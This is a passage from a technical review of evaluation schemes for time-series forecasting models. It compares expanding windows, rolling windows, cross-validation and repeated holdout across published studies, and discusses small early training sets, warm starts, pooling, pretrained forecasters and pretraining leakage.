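Chalvatzis also sampled whole months from a longer period instead of using only the latest ones. At six of the eight horizons, 24 months drawn at random from a 36-month period scored higher than the latest 24 consecutive months, even though they were older on average. Age alone therefore does not explain the long consecutive window's low scores, and noise may explain some of the difference. At the 5-minute horizon, six months drawn from the previous twelve, with a preference for recent ones, also scored higher than the latest six (1.90 vs. 1.35). The 95% interval for the average monthly gain was −0.01 to 1.23, so the advantage may be due to chance.

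Chalvatzis proposes a cleaner experiment as future work, which would draw different numbers of months from one fixed period under the same sampling rule. The training sets would then differ in size but have roughly the same average age. Drawing single observations would work less well, because the windows of neighbouring observations overlap so much that dropping half of them removes little information.

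## Studies that test the evaluation schemes themselves

Several groups have tested how reliable fold averages are by comparing each evaluation scheme's error estimate with the error that the same model later made on new data. Expanding-window evaluation overstated the later error in some of these studies and understated it in others. Small early training sets explain only part of the overstatement, and few of the studies used deep networks.

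### The common design

Most of the studies follow the same steps:

1. Set aside the last part of each series, usually 20 or 30%.
2. Use one scheme on the remaining data to estimate the model's error.
3. Train the model on all the remaining data and measure its error on the part set aside.
4. Subtract this later error from the estimate.

A positive difference means the scheme overstated the error. The average difference over many series is the scheme's bias, and the average squared difference reflects both the bias and the spread.

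The model in step 3 trains on more data than the models in a time-ordered scheme, so the design measures how well a scheme estimates the loss at the end of the learning curve, not the average loss along the curve. The part set aside is also a single period, and the error on it depends on how hard that period is to predict, so researchers need hundreds of series or simulations.

### Estimating the error and choosing the model

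A scheme can estimate errors well and still pick the wrong model. Suppose the later errors of two models are 10 and 12. Estimates of 11.5 and 11 are closer to these than estimates of 15 and 17, but only the second pair ranks the models correctly. Because overstating every model's error by the same amount doesn't change the choice, Schnaubelt (2019) argues in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes* that low variance matters more than low bias when choosing a model.

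But the early folds don't overstate every model's error by the same amount, so an expanding-window average can have low variance and still consistently favour the wrong model, as in the invented ten-block example.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, measured how often evaluation schemes lead to selecting the best model. They used 3,111 series, mostly daily series of at least 500 observations from the M4 forecasting competition. They applied each of ten schemes to the first 70% of each series to select one of 50 models. The selected model was the best on the last 30% in only 7 to 10% of cases, compared with 2% for a random pick. However, its error was on average only 0.28 to 0.58% higher than the best model's, depending on the scheme. This gap was considerably larger on short series.

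The choice of scheme changed the average loss by at most about 0.3 percentage points. This may not hold when choosing between a deep network and a simple model, because the 50 candidates were typical machine learning regression methods, whose learning curves may have been more alike.

The same study also tried averaging each model's rank across folds instead of its errors, which could limit the effect of a bad first fold. In the ten-block example, this reverses the choice, giving the deep model an average rank of 1.39 and the simple model 1.61. The reversal happens because losing fold 1 by a wide margin counts no more than losing it narrowly. On the real series, the two methods chose models about equally well.

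### Tests on stationary series

Early comparisons favoured cross-validation. *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (Bergmeir and Benítez, 2012) compared it with a single test on the last block, using artificial and real series. According to Schnaubelt, cross-validation gave steadier error estimates, and ignoring the time order did no practical harm.

*On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation* (Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez, 2014) recommended blocked cross-validation, which keeps each test block in one piece, because it uses all the data and so estimates the error more precisely. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) added a theoretical argument and simulated each of three stationary processes 1,000 times. With series of 200 values, cross-validation was more accurate than a single split as long as the model had the right form.

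These results are weak evidence against expanding windows, because the studies usually compared cross-validation with a single late block. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019, *Evaluating time series forecasting models*) point out that this favours cross-validation, which averages several scores while a single block gives only one. They also object that most of the series were artificial and stationary, and therefore had no drift.

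### Tests on real series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič compared 11 evaluation schemes on 62 real time series, recorded half-hourly, hourly or daily. They estimated the error on the first 70% of each series, then measured it on the last 30%. Their main model was a rule-based regression, but a random forest and a regularised linear regression led to similar conclusions. In the expanding scheme, the first fold trained on only about a tenth of the estimation data.

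On the real series, the time-ordered schemes tended to overstate the later error, and cross-validation tended to understate it. Small early training sets would push the expanding-window estimate upward. However, the single splits, which trained on 70% of the estimation data, also tended to overstate the error, so early folds can't be the only cause. Another possible cause is that every time-ordered scheme trains on less data than the final model does.

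Repeated holdout was the most accurate scheme on average. It trains on the 60% of observations just before each of ten random dates and tests on the next 10%, so every model has a large training set and the average still covers several periods. A single late split came second. Shuffled cross-validation gave the best estimates on the 31 stationary series, while repeated holdout and the single split did best on the other 31.

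The three researchers later enlarged the study to 174 series of 500 to 4,000 observations each. Repeated holdout was again best on the non-stationary series, and blocked cross-validation was best on the stationary ones. Expanding-window evaluation in blocks did better than the rolling version, but like most schemes it overestimated the error. Blocked cross-validation also overestimated the error, whereas it had underestimated it in the first study, so the direction of the bias depends partly on the choice of series.

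If small early training sets were the main source of inaccuracy, expanding-window estimates should become more accurate relative to those from the other schemes as series get longer. In the first version of the study, the researchers varied the length of simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values and saw no noticeable effect on the schemes' accuracy.

Their simulations with 200 values also gave mixed results. The expanding and rolling schemes gave the best estimates when each value depended on the previous three, although the first block had only about 14 observations. They gave the worst estimates when the process was driven by the previous random shock. The simulations used a regression on five past values, which needs few examples, so a deep network could behave very differently.

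### Series that change slowly

Schnaubelt studied how drift affects the schemes by simulating series whose rules change gradually or in jumps. Each series had 10,000 values, and each value depended on up to five previous ones. Schnaubelt set aside the last 2,000 values, applied eight schemes to the first 8,000, and repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of change. The expanding window had ten folds and trained on 3,200 values in the first, so even that fold had enough data for a small model.

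The model was a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. The score was the share of the variance in the test values that the predictions did not explain. The table gives the root-mean-square gap between the estimated and later scores, in percentage points.

| Change in the series | Last 10% | Last 30% | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Rolling window | Expanding window |
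|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Mean drifts at random | 9.4 | 11.9 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Dependence on the past fades steadily | 3.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Dependence on the past jumps | 8.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Dependence on the past moves in cycles | 6.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The expanding window was never the worst scheme in the table. The single test on the last 10% was the most accurate on the series whose dependence on the past changed abruptly, probably because the last block most resembles the future. It was the least accurate on the series without change and on the cyclical ones, where a recent block has no special advantage and one test period gives a noisy estimate.

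On the unchanging series, expanding-window evaluation overstated the unexplained share by an average of 0.38 percentage points for a linear regression. Schnaubelt expects an overstatement there because the folds train on fewer observations than the final model, but the published figures suggest that another cause matters more. Testing on the last 10% of the data overstated the share by 0.24 points, while testing on the last 30%, which leaves less data for training, overstated it by only 0.02.

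A rough calculation supports this. A linear regression with five inputs trained on $n$ values has an excess error of at most about $5/n$ of the variance. This bound averages 0.10 percentage points over the ten expanding folds, compared with 0.06 for a model trained on all 8,000 values. Training size therefore accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.38 points.

The length of the test blocks probably explains most of the rest. The score divides the squared error by the variance of the test values. Neighbouring values in these series are similar, so a short block usually varies less than the whole series, and the same error is a larger share of its variance. The expanding window's test blocks had 480 values, compared with 800 in the last 10% and 2,400 in the last 30%.

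When the series' dependence on its past weakened steadily, the bias reversed. The series became harder to predict, so every scheme tested on easier data than the future data. For the linear regression, the expanding window understated the unexplained share by 1.8 points, and the test on the last 10% understated it by 0.8.

### When a single late block is better

Schnaubelt also varied how much the dependence weakened over the series. When it weakened by less than about 6%, every scheme except the single late block was about equally accurate for a linear regression. Between about 6% and 18%, the time-ordered schemes that average several tests did best, and above about 18% the single late block did.

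The best scheme also depended on the length of the series. With 10% fading, blocked cross-validation gave the best estimates on series shorter than about 2,000 values, and the single late block gave the best estimates on the longest series, which had up to 50,000 values.

A formula from the same paper explains this pattern. Suppose each value depends on the previous one with a coefficient $\phi$ that changes slowly. Let $\phi_t$ be its value in the middle of the training period and $\phi_v$ its value at the time of the test. Leaving out a correction for curved changes, a model trained on $n$ values explains a share of the variance of about

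$$R^2 \approx \phi_v^2 - (\phi_v - \phi_t)^2 - \frac{1-\phi_t^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the most that any model could explain. The second is the reduction caused by drift, and the third is the reduction caused by limited training data. If $\phi$ falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the reduction from drift is 0.0025. The reduction from limited data is 0.0075 with 100 training values, 0.0025 with 300, and 0.00075 with 1,000. In this example, limited data therefore has a larger effect than drift only below 300 training values.

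The formula describes a model with a single coefficient. If the error from having little data grew in proportion to the number of weights, as in Amari and Murata's result, a network with 1,000 weights would need 300,000 values before drift mattered more than the shortage of data. Real networks probably need fewer, but the calculation suggests that Schnaubelt's results for small models understate how much early folds can distort the estimate for a deep model.

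### A test on share prices

Schnaubelt repeated the comparison on shares of large American companies in the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2015. Each of 1,000 runs used 250 randomly chosen shares over 1,000 trading days, or 250,000 observations. The models predicted whether a share would do better than the median share that day.

For the neural network, expanding-window evaluation understated the later error rate by an average of 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for a test on the last 10% of the data and 0.43 for shuffled cross-validation. The last-10% test had less bias on average, but its estimates were typically further from the later error, with a gap of 0.71 points compared with 0.62 for the expanding window. Schnaubelt's version of rolling-origin evaluation, which tests each expanding fold on all the remaining data instead of only the next block, had the smallest typical gap, 0.57 points.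 These differences matter because typical accuracy on such tasks is only about 54%.

The first fold trained on about 80,000 observations, and the network had only about 330 weights, so we can't infer anything from the understatement about a large network trained on a few hundred observations. It does show that an expanding-window average isn't always pessimistic, since the market may become harder to predict after the tests end.

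### Data streams

Researchers who work on data streams, where observations arrive continuously, have long known that early errors raise a running average of the error. In 2009, João Gama, Raquel Sebastião and Pedro Pereira Rodrigues described the prequential error as pessimistic compared with an estimate from separate test data. Hidalgo and colleagues reported in 2019 that the growing-window version overstates the error.

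Gama and colleagues recommend that the average should gradually forget old scores. One way is to average only the most recent ones. Another is a fading factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which gives the estimate after $K$ folds as

$$E_K = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda^{K-k} S_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda^{K-k}},$$

where $S_k$ is the error in fold $k$. The model still trains on all the data, and only the old scores lose weight. In the ten-block example, a fading factor of 0.5 halves the weight with each step back in time. The deep model's average loss falls from 0.541 to 0.459, and the simple model's from 0.516 to 0.507, so the deep model now looks better. The cost is a noisier estimate, because a few recent test blocks carry most of the weight.

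### Deep classifiers for detecting car faults

Hespeler, Moriano and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation*, compared expanding and rolling windows using five deep classifiers and three shallow ones. They ran a 2013 Ford Fusion Hybrid on a test stand and repeatedly switched off the power injector or the spark plug for 4 to 25 seconds. The classifiers had to detect the faults from more than 300 signals on the car's internal network. One dataset had 2,490 time steps (about four minutes of driving) and the other had 1,500 (about two and a half minutes).

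The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between finding faults and raising false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The table gives the median over tests with three to nine folds.

| Classifier | Type | Expanding window | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Deep | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| TCN | Deep | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| LSTM+FCN | Deep | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| InceptionTime | Deep | 0.60 | 0.83 |
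| ROCKET | Deep | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | Shallow | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | Shallow | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost | Shallow | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With the expanding window, the deep classifiers had a median of 0.60 and the shallow ones 0.65. With the rolling window, the medians were 0.81 and 0.80. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the top-ranked classifier changed with the scheme. The random forest led by a wide margin with the expanding window and came fifth with the rolling one, while ROCKET moved from second to first. ROCKET is a borderline deep classifier, because it trains a simple linear classifier on the outputs of random filters.

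Hespeler and colleagues conclude that the rolling window is the more reliable scheme. They did not set aside a later period to check either scheme, so the rolling window's higher scores could be closer to the classifiers' future performance or too high.

The two schemes also used different training window lengths and different test blocks. The share of faults in the test blocks varied from none to all, which affects the score directly because a random classifier scores about 0.5 when half the block is faulty and about 0.8 when four fifths is. The researchers also dropped blocks that contained only faults or only normal driving, which were common with the rolling window. They acknowledge that the difference in class balance limits the comparison.

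The results by number of folds show little sign that small early training sets hurt the deep classifiers. Using more folds usually makes the first training set smaller, yet the median expanding-window score was 0.61 with three folds and 0.62 with nine. Small early training sets may still have had an effect, and Hespeler and colleagues name the small datasets and the default settings as limitations.

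Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič found that repeated holdout was the most accurate scheme on non-stationary series. Hespeler and colleagues describe that study as finding expanding windows best for such series, and present their own result as disagreeing with it. The two studies also measured different things, since Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič compared each scheme's estimates with later errors, while Hespeler and colleagues compared the scores themselves.

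### Deep forecasters trained on many series

In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) trained ten neural network architectures on 11 datasets, each a collection of series. They set aside the end of every series to check the networks against later data. They also kept 30% of the series out of training altogether, to imitate new products or customers that appear after a model is trained.

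The usual scheme splits the data by time and trains on all the available series. The alternative also splits the data by series, so the model trains on the past of some series and then forecasts the latest values of the others from their history. With five folds, each model trains on about 80% of the series and never learns from only the first months of the record. However, all the folds are tested on the same period, so an unusual period affects every fold.

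For these deep networks, splitting by time gave a slightly better estimate of the later error, but splitting by series selected models that forecast better. This may be partly because some of the final test series were new to the model, and splitting by series favors models that handle new series well. The study compared these two ways of splitting, so it does not show how much small early folds harm a deep network.

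### More test periods or larger training sets

Li's inequality implies that a tester with a fixed amount of data must choose between more test periods and larger training sets. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) argues for using several out-of-sample folds to choose a model, because a single late validation block may not resemble the future. For example, a model may predict one year's influenza cases well because that season was unusual.

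The trade-off can be written as a sum. Suppose each test period adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to the score, and there is no drift. If the scheme averages $K$ folds, the expected squared error of its estimate is

$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e(n_k) - e(n_{\text{final}})\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}.$$

The first part is the squared bias from training on less data than the final model, and the second is the noise from the test periods. The noise of the future period itself is the same for every scheme, so it doesn't affect the comparison. For the ten-block example, the final model trains on all ten blocks, and the values are:

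| Folds in the average | Bias, deep model | Bias, simple model | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.096 | 0.011 | $0.33s$ |
| Last three | 0.012 | 0.001 | $0.58s$ |
| Last one | 0.005 | 0.001 | $s$ |

For the simple model, averaging all nine folds gives a better estimate than the last fold alone when $s$ exceeds about 0.011. For the deep model, $s$ has to exceed about 0.10, more than a fifth of its final loss. Between these two values, averaging all nine folds is therefore a good choice for the simple model but a poor one for the deep model. For the deep model, averaging the last three folds is better than using the last fold alone when $s$ is above about 0.013, and better than averaging all nine when $s$ is below about 0.20.

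Real folds are not independent, because their test periods belong to the same history and their training sets overlap, so extra folds may reduce the noise by less than the formula predicts. In Schnaubelt's share price test, the gap between the estimated error and the later error had a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points with a single test on the last 10% and 0.58 with ten expanding folds. The reduction was small partly because both figures include the noise of the later period, which no scheme can remove.

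Repeated holdout limits both problems by setting a minimum training size and spreading its tests over the rest of the record. With 60% of the data in every training set, the tests can cover at most the last 40%. The method's success on non-stationary series suggests that skipping the earliest test periods loses little accuracy, at least with the small models in those experiments.

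## How applied studies reduce the effect of small early training sets

Forecasters can limit the effect of small early training sets by using a longer initial window, carrying over weights from an earlier fold, adding data from other series, or starting from a pretrained forecaster. They can also change how much the early scores count without changing the models. Each practice has a drawback, usually fewer test periods, more computing time or a higher risk of leakage.

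### A long initial window

The simplest remedy is to delay the first test. Suppose again that excess error is proportional to $n^{-a}$, and that the tester refits often, so that the training set grows almost smoothly from a share $\alpha$ of the series to all of it. The average excess error is then

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{1-a}}{(1-a)(1-\alpha)}$$

times the excess error at the end. For $a = 1$, the factor is $-\ln\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

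| Initial window | Share of series tested | $a = 0.3$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.27 | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.72 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) uses the first 60% of its data, up to August 2020, as the first training set. It forecasts Canadian inflation from past inflation and unemployment, using 172 months of data from January 2012 to April 2026. It compares ARIMA, a vector autoregression (VAR, a linear model of both series together), a random forest, XGBoost and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU.

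The networks predict from the previous twelve months, so even this long initial window gives them only about 90 training examples, and the full record gives about 160. An LSTM of the size Agyekum used has about 4,500 weights. The long initial window makes the folds similar, but even the last has too little data. Agyekum suspects that overfitting caused the networks' poor long-range forecasts. The VAR also had too little data, since each of its two equations had 23 coefficients to estimate from about 93 months.

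The late start also means that the study measures how the models coped with one large shock. The first eight years, when inflation was low and stable, are all in the training data. The tests begin in September 2020, during the pandemic, and cover the climb to 8.1% in 2022 and the fall back towards 2%. This leaves 57 test points for forecasts one, three and six months ahead, and 45 for forecasts twelve months ahead. Those 45 overlap so much that they amount to fewer than four separate years. With a 30% initial window, the tests would have included nearly four calm years, but the first networks would have had about 40 training examples.

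The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.486 | 1.783 | 3.320 |
| VAR | 0.570 | 2.147 | 4.057 |
| Random forest | 1.123 | 1.315 | 1.069 |
| XGBoost | 0.920 | 1.294 | 0.943 |
| LSTM | 0.964 | 2.647 | 3.030 |
| GRU | 0.648 | 3.050 | 3.343 |

Agyekum refitted the tree models every month but the networks only every three months, to save computing time. Over the 57 test months, each tree model was trained 57 times and each network about 19 times. The networks' training sets were never more than two months behind, or about 2% of the data, but in 2021 and 2022 the newest months were the most informative. The schedule probably didn't decide the ranking. The GRU beat both tree models one month ahead despite its older weights, and a delay of two months can hardly explain an error more than three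 times as large at twelve months. Refitting the tree models every three months as well would have settled this with very little extra computing time. Networks this small also train quickly on 160 examples, so monthly refits should have been feasible.

The tree models' twelve-month results need more caution. XGBoost's error is nearly the same twelve months ahead as one month ahead, and lower than at six months. Tree models build forecasts from the labels in their training data, so they can hardly predict values above the highest label. A model making a forecast in mid-2021 for mid-2022 had no labels near 8%. One possible explanation for the low twelve-month error is that labels from after the forecast date entered the training sets, although Agyekum states that every model used only data available at the time.

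Networks can do well with a first training set of about 100 observations. In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) estimates Singapore's GDP growth for the current quarter from about seventy indicators. The data begin in 1990 and the tests in 2017, so the first training set has 108 quarters, or 81% of the record. Neural networks, penalised linear models and methods that compress the indicators into a few components typically had errors 40 to 60% lower than benchmarks such as a random walk. Attolico tuned the settings within the expanding window, whereas Agyekum used fixed settings. Current indicators also carry more information about the present quarter than past inflation does about next year's inflation. The long first window leaves only 26 quarters for testing. These include the pandemic, when a random walk does very badly, so the improvement may not be as large in calmer years.

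Daily data make the choice much easier. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, requires 1,000 trading days, about four years, before the first forecast. For the shares in the study, this is 36% of the record and leaves 1,786 daily forecasts. Brini uses a rolling window, so the econometric models train on 1,000 days at every date and there are no small early folds.

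### Starting from the previous fold's weights

In a warm start, the tester begins each fold with the weights from the previous fold and continues training on the enlarged dataset. These weights are already close to useful values, so the network needs fewer passes. In the ten-block example, training from scratch for 50 epochs in each of the nine folds takes 2,250 passes through a block. With a warm start, training fold 1 for 50 epochs and each later fold for 10 epochs on all the data so far takes 490 passes, 78% fewer.

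Warm starts do little for the early folds. Fold 1 has no earlier weights to start from, and fold 2 still has only two blocks to learn from. A warm start helps when the early networks had too few training steps, because the steps add up over the folds, but it adds no information about the series. It can also reduce final accuracy, as Bornschein and colleagues found with images. An unlucky set of starting weights may affect every later fold, so the fold scores are less independent than they look. A tester can check for this by also training the last fold from scratch and comparing the two scores.

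The computation needed to train large networks from scratch can limit a study's whole design. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, forecast next-day share returns with an expanding window that starts in 1990 and grows by a year at a time. They trained new networks from scratch for each of the 23 test years, 2001 to 2023, and the whole project took about 50,000 hours of GPU time. To keep this feasible, they limited the networks trained from scratch to about 46 million weights, although public versions of the same model have up to 710 million.

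In the same study, Rahimikia and colleagues compared different starting points for training. They took Chronos, a forecasting network that Amazon researchers had pretrained on series from many fields, and trained it further on American share returns. They also trained a smaller Chronos on those returns from random weights. They judged the forecasts by a portfolio that buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sells the tenth with the lowest. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) never exceeded 0.07 for the network that started from the public weights. For the network trained from random weights, it was 4.89 with the past 252 days as input and 5.42 with 512 days. This is only indirect evidence about warm starts, because the networks also differ in size and the public weights came from other data rather than from an earlier fold, but it does show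 that starting weights that look useful can be worse than random ones.

### Training one network on many series

A network trained on 100 related series has 100 times as many examples in fold 1 as a network trained on one. Zanotti cites theoretical work by Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman showing that one shared model can match separate models even when the series are not similar. Zanotti also warns that a single model can be unstable when the series differ a lot.

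The gain is smaller than the number of examples suggests, because related series move together. If every pair among $S$ series has correlation $\rho$, an average over them is only as precise as an average over

$$\frac{S}{1 + (S-1)\rho}$$

independent series. With 100 series, this is about 17 when $\rho$ is 0.05 and about 3 when $\rho$ is 0.3. Pooling also adds no test periods, since all the series go through the same crisis at the same time.

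*Time-Varying Factor-Augmented Models for Volatility Forecasting* (2025) compares the two approaches on five cryptocurrencies. It scores seven-day volatility forecasts by their benefit to an investor, as a percentage of wealth, so higher is better. The last column gives the scores of a simple linear model that uses five past values and trains on one coin.

| Coin | LSTM trained on one coin | LSTM trained on all coins | Simple linear model |
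|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 3.66 | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Ether | 3.58 | 3.60 | 3.51 |
| XRP | 2.36 | 2.48 | 3.14 |
| Cardano | 3.31 | 3.45 | 3.62 |
| Litecoin | 3.68 | 3.69 | 3.59 |

Pooling made almost no difference for the three coins on which the LSTM already beat the linear model. Pooling helped most on XRP and Cardano, where the LSTM did worst, but the linear model still did better on both.

Rahimikia and colleagues pooled data on a much larger scale. Their biggest American training set had 131 million daily returns. Adding shares from other countries brought it to 445 million, and adding monthly company characteristics as separate series brought it to 1.7 billion values. With 512 days of input, training on the largest set instead of American returns alone raised the Sharpe ratio of a small version of TimesFM, a forecasting network designed at Google, from about 3.6 to 7.62. CatBoost, the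 strongest conventional model by this measure, had a ratio of 6.39 with American data. Pooling across countries did not consistently help the conventional models and made some worse.

Replacing the company characteristics with artificial series brought similar gains, so the benefit may come from the amount and variety of the data rather than from information about companies. All these ratios exclude trading costs. At 0.4%, the highest trading cost that Rahimikia and colleagues tested, every model in their cost tables lost money.

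### Using a pretrained forecaster

In zero-shot forecasting, a pretrained model takes the recent values of a new series as input and predicts the next ones without any change to its weights. Every fold uses the same weights, so fold 1 has no training set that could be too small.

Even when a model needs no training, the early folds may have too little history to use as input. Rahimikia and colleagues measured how much of the variation in share returns zero-shot Chronos explained, compared with always forecasting zero. A negative figure means that the zero forecast was better. The result was −46.9% with five days of input, −23.8% with 21, −2.5% with 252 and −1.4% with 512. An early fold with only a few weeks of data would therefore greatly understate how well Chronos performs with longer input.

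Korir, Mbalu, Aranotu and Tekenah (2026), in *When Do Neural Forecasters Help?*, compared pretrained, neural and simple models with an expanding window on the daily returns and volatility of five major cryptocurrencies. Harbourfront Technologies' *Walk-Forward Analysis for Cryptocurrency Forecasting* (2026) quotes their conclusions:

- For returns one day ahead, ARIMA was the strongest model.
- For returns seven days ahead, zero-shot Chronos was marginally ahead.
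- For volatility one day ahead, the transformer PatchTST had a clear lead.
- For volatility seven days ahead, PatchTST had a smaller and less certain lead.

A neural network still won at forecasting volatility with an expanding window. Volatility is easier to learn than daily returns, because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days while daily returns are close to random. Small training sets can't be the only reason ARIMA led on one-day returns, because Chronos, which had no training set in the test, also lost to it. Korir and colleagues point out that they covered only five assets and one pretrained model.

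*An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026) finds the same difference between returns and persistent series in a comparison of about a dozen methods on several asset classes. Returns were nearly unforecastable for every family of methods, while machine learning and hybrid methods did better on bank indicators and on basis spreads, the price gaps between closely related contracts. *Quantifying Cryptocurrency Unpredictability* (2025) tests five cryptocurrencies with windows of three years, one year and six months. Statistical methods consistently beat machine learning and deep networks, but most of the elaborate ones were no better than naive forecasts.

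In volatility forecasting, the choice of pretrained model matters greatly. Brini compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric models on 50 assets. The main benchmark was Log-HAR, which regresses log volatility on its averages over the last day, week and month. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the pretrained models' losses ranged from 0.984 to 1.535 times Log-HAR's. Only the smallest, Tiny Time Mixers, which has fewer than a million weights, beat Log-HAR at every horizon, and it did so by a small margin.

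A comparison between pretrained models and networks trained on the target series is also unequal by design, because the pretrained models have already learned from huge outside datasets. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) gives every model the same 512 past values and tests them at ten successive dates in 2024–2026, but the networks without pretraining learn from one share's history between 2014 and 2024. The study therefore describes its results as an "as-used comparison", and they can't show which network design is better.

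### When the pretraining data include the test period

Expanding-window evaluation keeps the future out of the training data only if the tester does all the training. A pretrained forecasting model released in 2025 may have trained on data up to 2024. If a fold tests it on 2021, its weights may already contain information from 2021 and later, even if the tester's own training data stops at 2020. This can happen even if the pretraining data did not include the tested series, because the model could learn how a slump and recovery unfold from records of other share prices, electricity use or air travel during the pandemic.

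This leak is potentially largest in the early folds, because more of the pretraining data come after their test periods. The pretrained model may therefore get its largest unfair advantage in the same folds where a network trained from scratch is weakest because it has the least data.

Developers rarely publish when their training data end. Brini therefore compares each model's accuracy before and after the date its weight file last changed, since the model can't have trained on later data. Brini also argues that leaks probably don't explain the results, because most pretrained models were less accurate than the benchmark, the best one had the least capacity to memorise, and the target, a volatility measure computed from five-minute prices, isn't in the known public collections.

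A safer method is to test only on data from after the release of every model. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, did this with futures on two American share indices, forecasting 5 to 120 minutes ahead. The main test ran from January 2025 into the spring of 2026, a period that may overlap with some models' training data. None of its 160 combinations of model, input type, horizon and market beat a forecast of no change. A second test used 39 trading days in September and October 2026, after the last release, and none of its 120 combinations beat that forecast. This method leaves only a short test period, and every new model moves the start date later.

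Rahimikia and colleagues avoid the leak by pretraining their own model for each test year, using only data up to that year. This restores the expanding window, but it makes the early training sets smaller again and requires far more computing time.

### Leaving out early folds or giving them less weight

A tester can also keep all the folds but average the scores of only those with enough training data, which suits someone who will never train the method on less. The minimum amount must be chosen without using these scores, for example from the amount of data the final user will have or from a learning curve measured on a different series.

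The same exclusion is biased if the tester chooses it after seeing the results. Suppose two models are equally good, and the difference between their scores in each of nine folds is independent noise, symmetric around zero. Using all nine folds, each model comes out ahead half the time. Someone who prefers one model and may drop any number of early folds, from none to eight, can find an average that puts it ahead with probability

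$$1 - \binom{18}{9}\Big/\,2^{18} \approx 0.81.$$

Even choosing between all nine folds and the last six raises the probability to about 0.60 if the noise is normally distributed. Honest testers face the same problem, because they are more likely to look for faults in a fold when its result surprises them. Hedges dropped the first FI-2010 fold after looking at it, so he called the exclusion exploratory.

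A tester can remove this freedom by writing down the rules first. Upadhyay fixed the data periods and the measures of success before scoring the main test, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan so that later changes would be visible. A model counted as better than the no-change forecast only if its error was at least 0.5% lower and the 95% interval for the error ratio lay entirely below 1. Upadhyay could still change the plan but had to disclose any changes. For example, when a side experiment with artificial signals proved too hard even for an ideal forecaster, Upadhyay added stronger signals and reported the change. One weakness is that Upadhyay stored the plan locally instead of registering it with a third party.

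Giving early folds less weight, as the fading factor does, is milder than dropping them. A simpler rule weights each fold by its number of training blocks, from 1 to 9 in the ten-block example. With these weights, the deep model's average loss is 0.490 and the simple model's is 0.510, so the deep model wins, as it does in the later folds. The weighted average is about as noisy as an equal average over 7.1 folds, so it loses less information than dropping the first three folds, which leaves six.

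Rahimikia and colleagues instead average their forecasting measures equally over the 23 test years, so the score for 2001, based on 11 years of training data, counts as much as the score for 2023, based on 33 years.

### Reporting every fold against its training size

Publishing each fold's score with its training size lets readers decide which folds matter. Raw scores aren't enough, because the test periods differ in difficulty. In Agyekum's study, the GRU's error one month ahead was 0.316 in late 2020, 0.818 during the rise in inflation and 0.389 after it. The error was lowest when the GRU had the least training data, because inflation was easy to predict in those months. Dividing by ARIMA's error in the same period gives 1.34, 1.40 and 1.08, so the GRU came closest to ARIMA when it had the most data. The first ratio is unreliable because late 2020 has at most four test points.

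Brini plots the relative accuracy of each pretrained model over time, using a moving window that covers 30% of the test dates. Tiny Time Mixers was more accurate than Log-HAR at nearly every date for forecasts one day and one week ahead, and at about two thirds of the dates for forecasts one month ahead. A single average would not have shown this difference.

An invented example shows what a full report could look like. A retailer has six years of weekly sales, starting in 2020, and wants to compare a linear model with a network. The first training set covers 2020, and each of the five later years is a test fold. The naive forecast repeats last week's sales. As a control, the retailer also trains the network in each fold on only the latest 52 weeks.

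| Test year | Training weeks | Naive | Linear | Network | Network, latest 52 weeks | Network ÷ naive | Control ÷ naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 52 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2022 | 104 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 2023 | 156 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 208 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 13.0 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 2025 | 260 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
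| Mean | | 11.2 | 8.96 | 9.58 | 12.14 | 0.86 | 1.08 |

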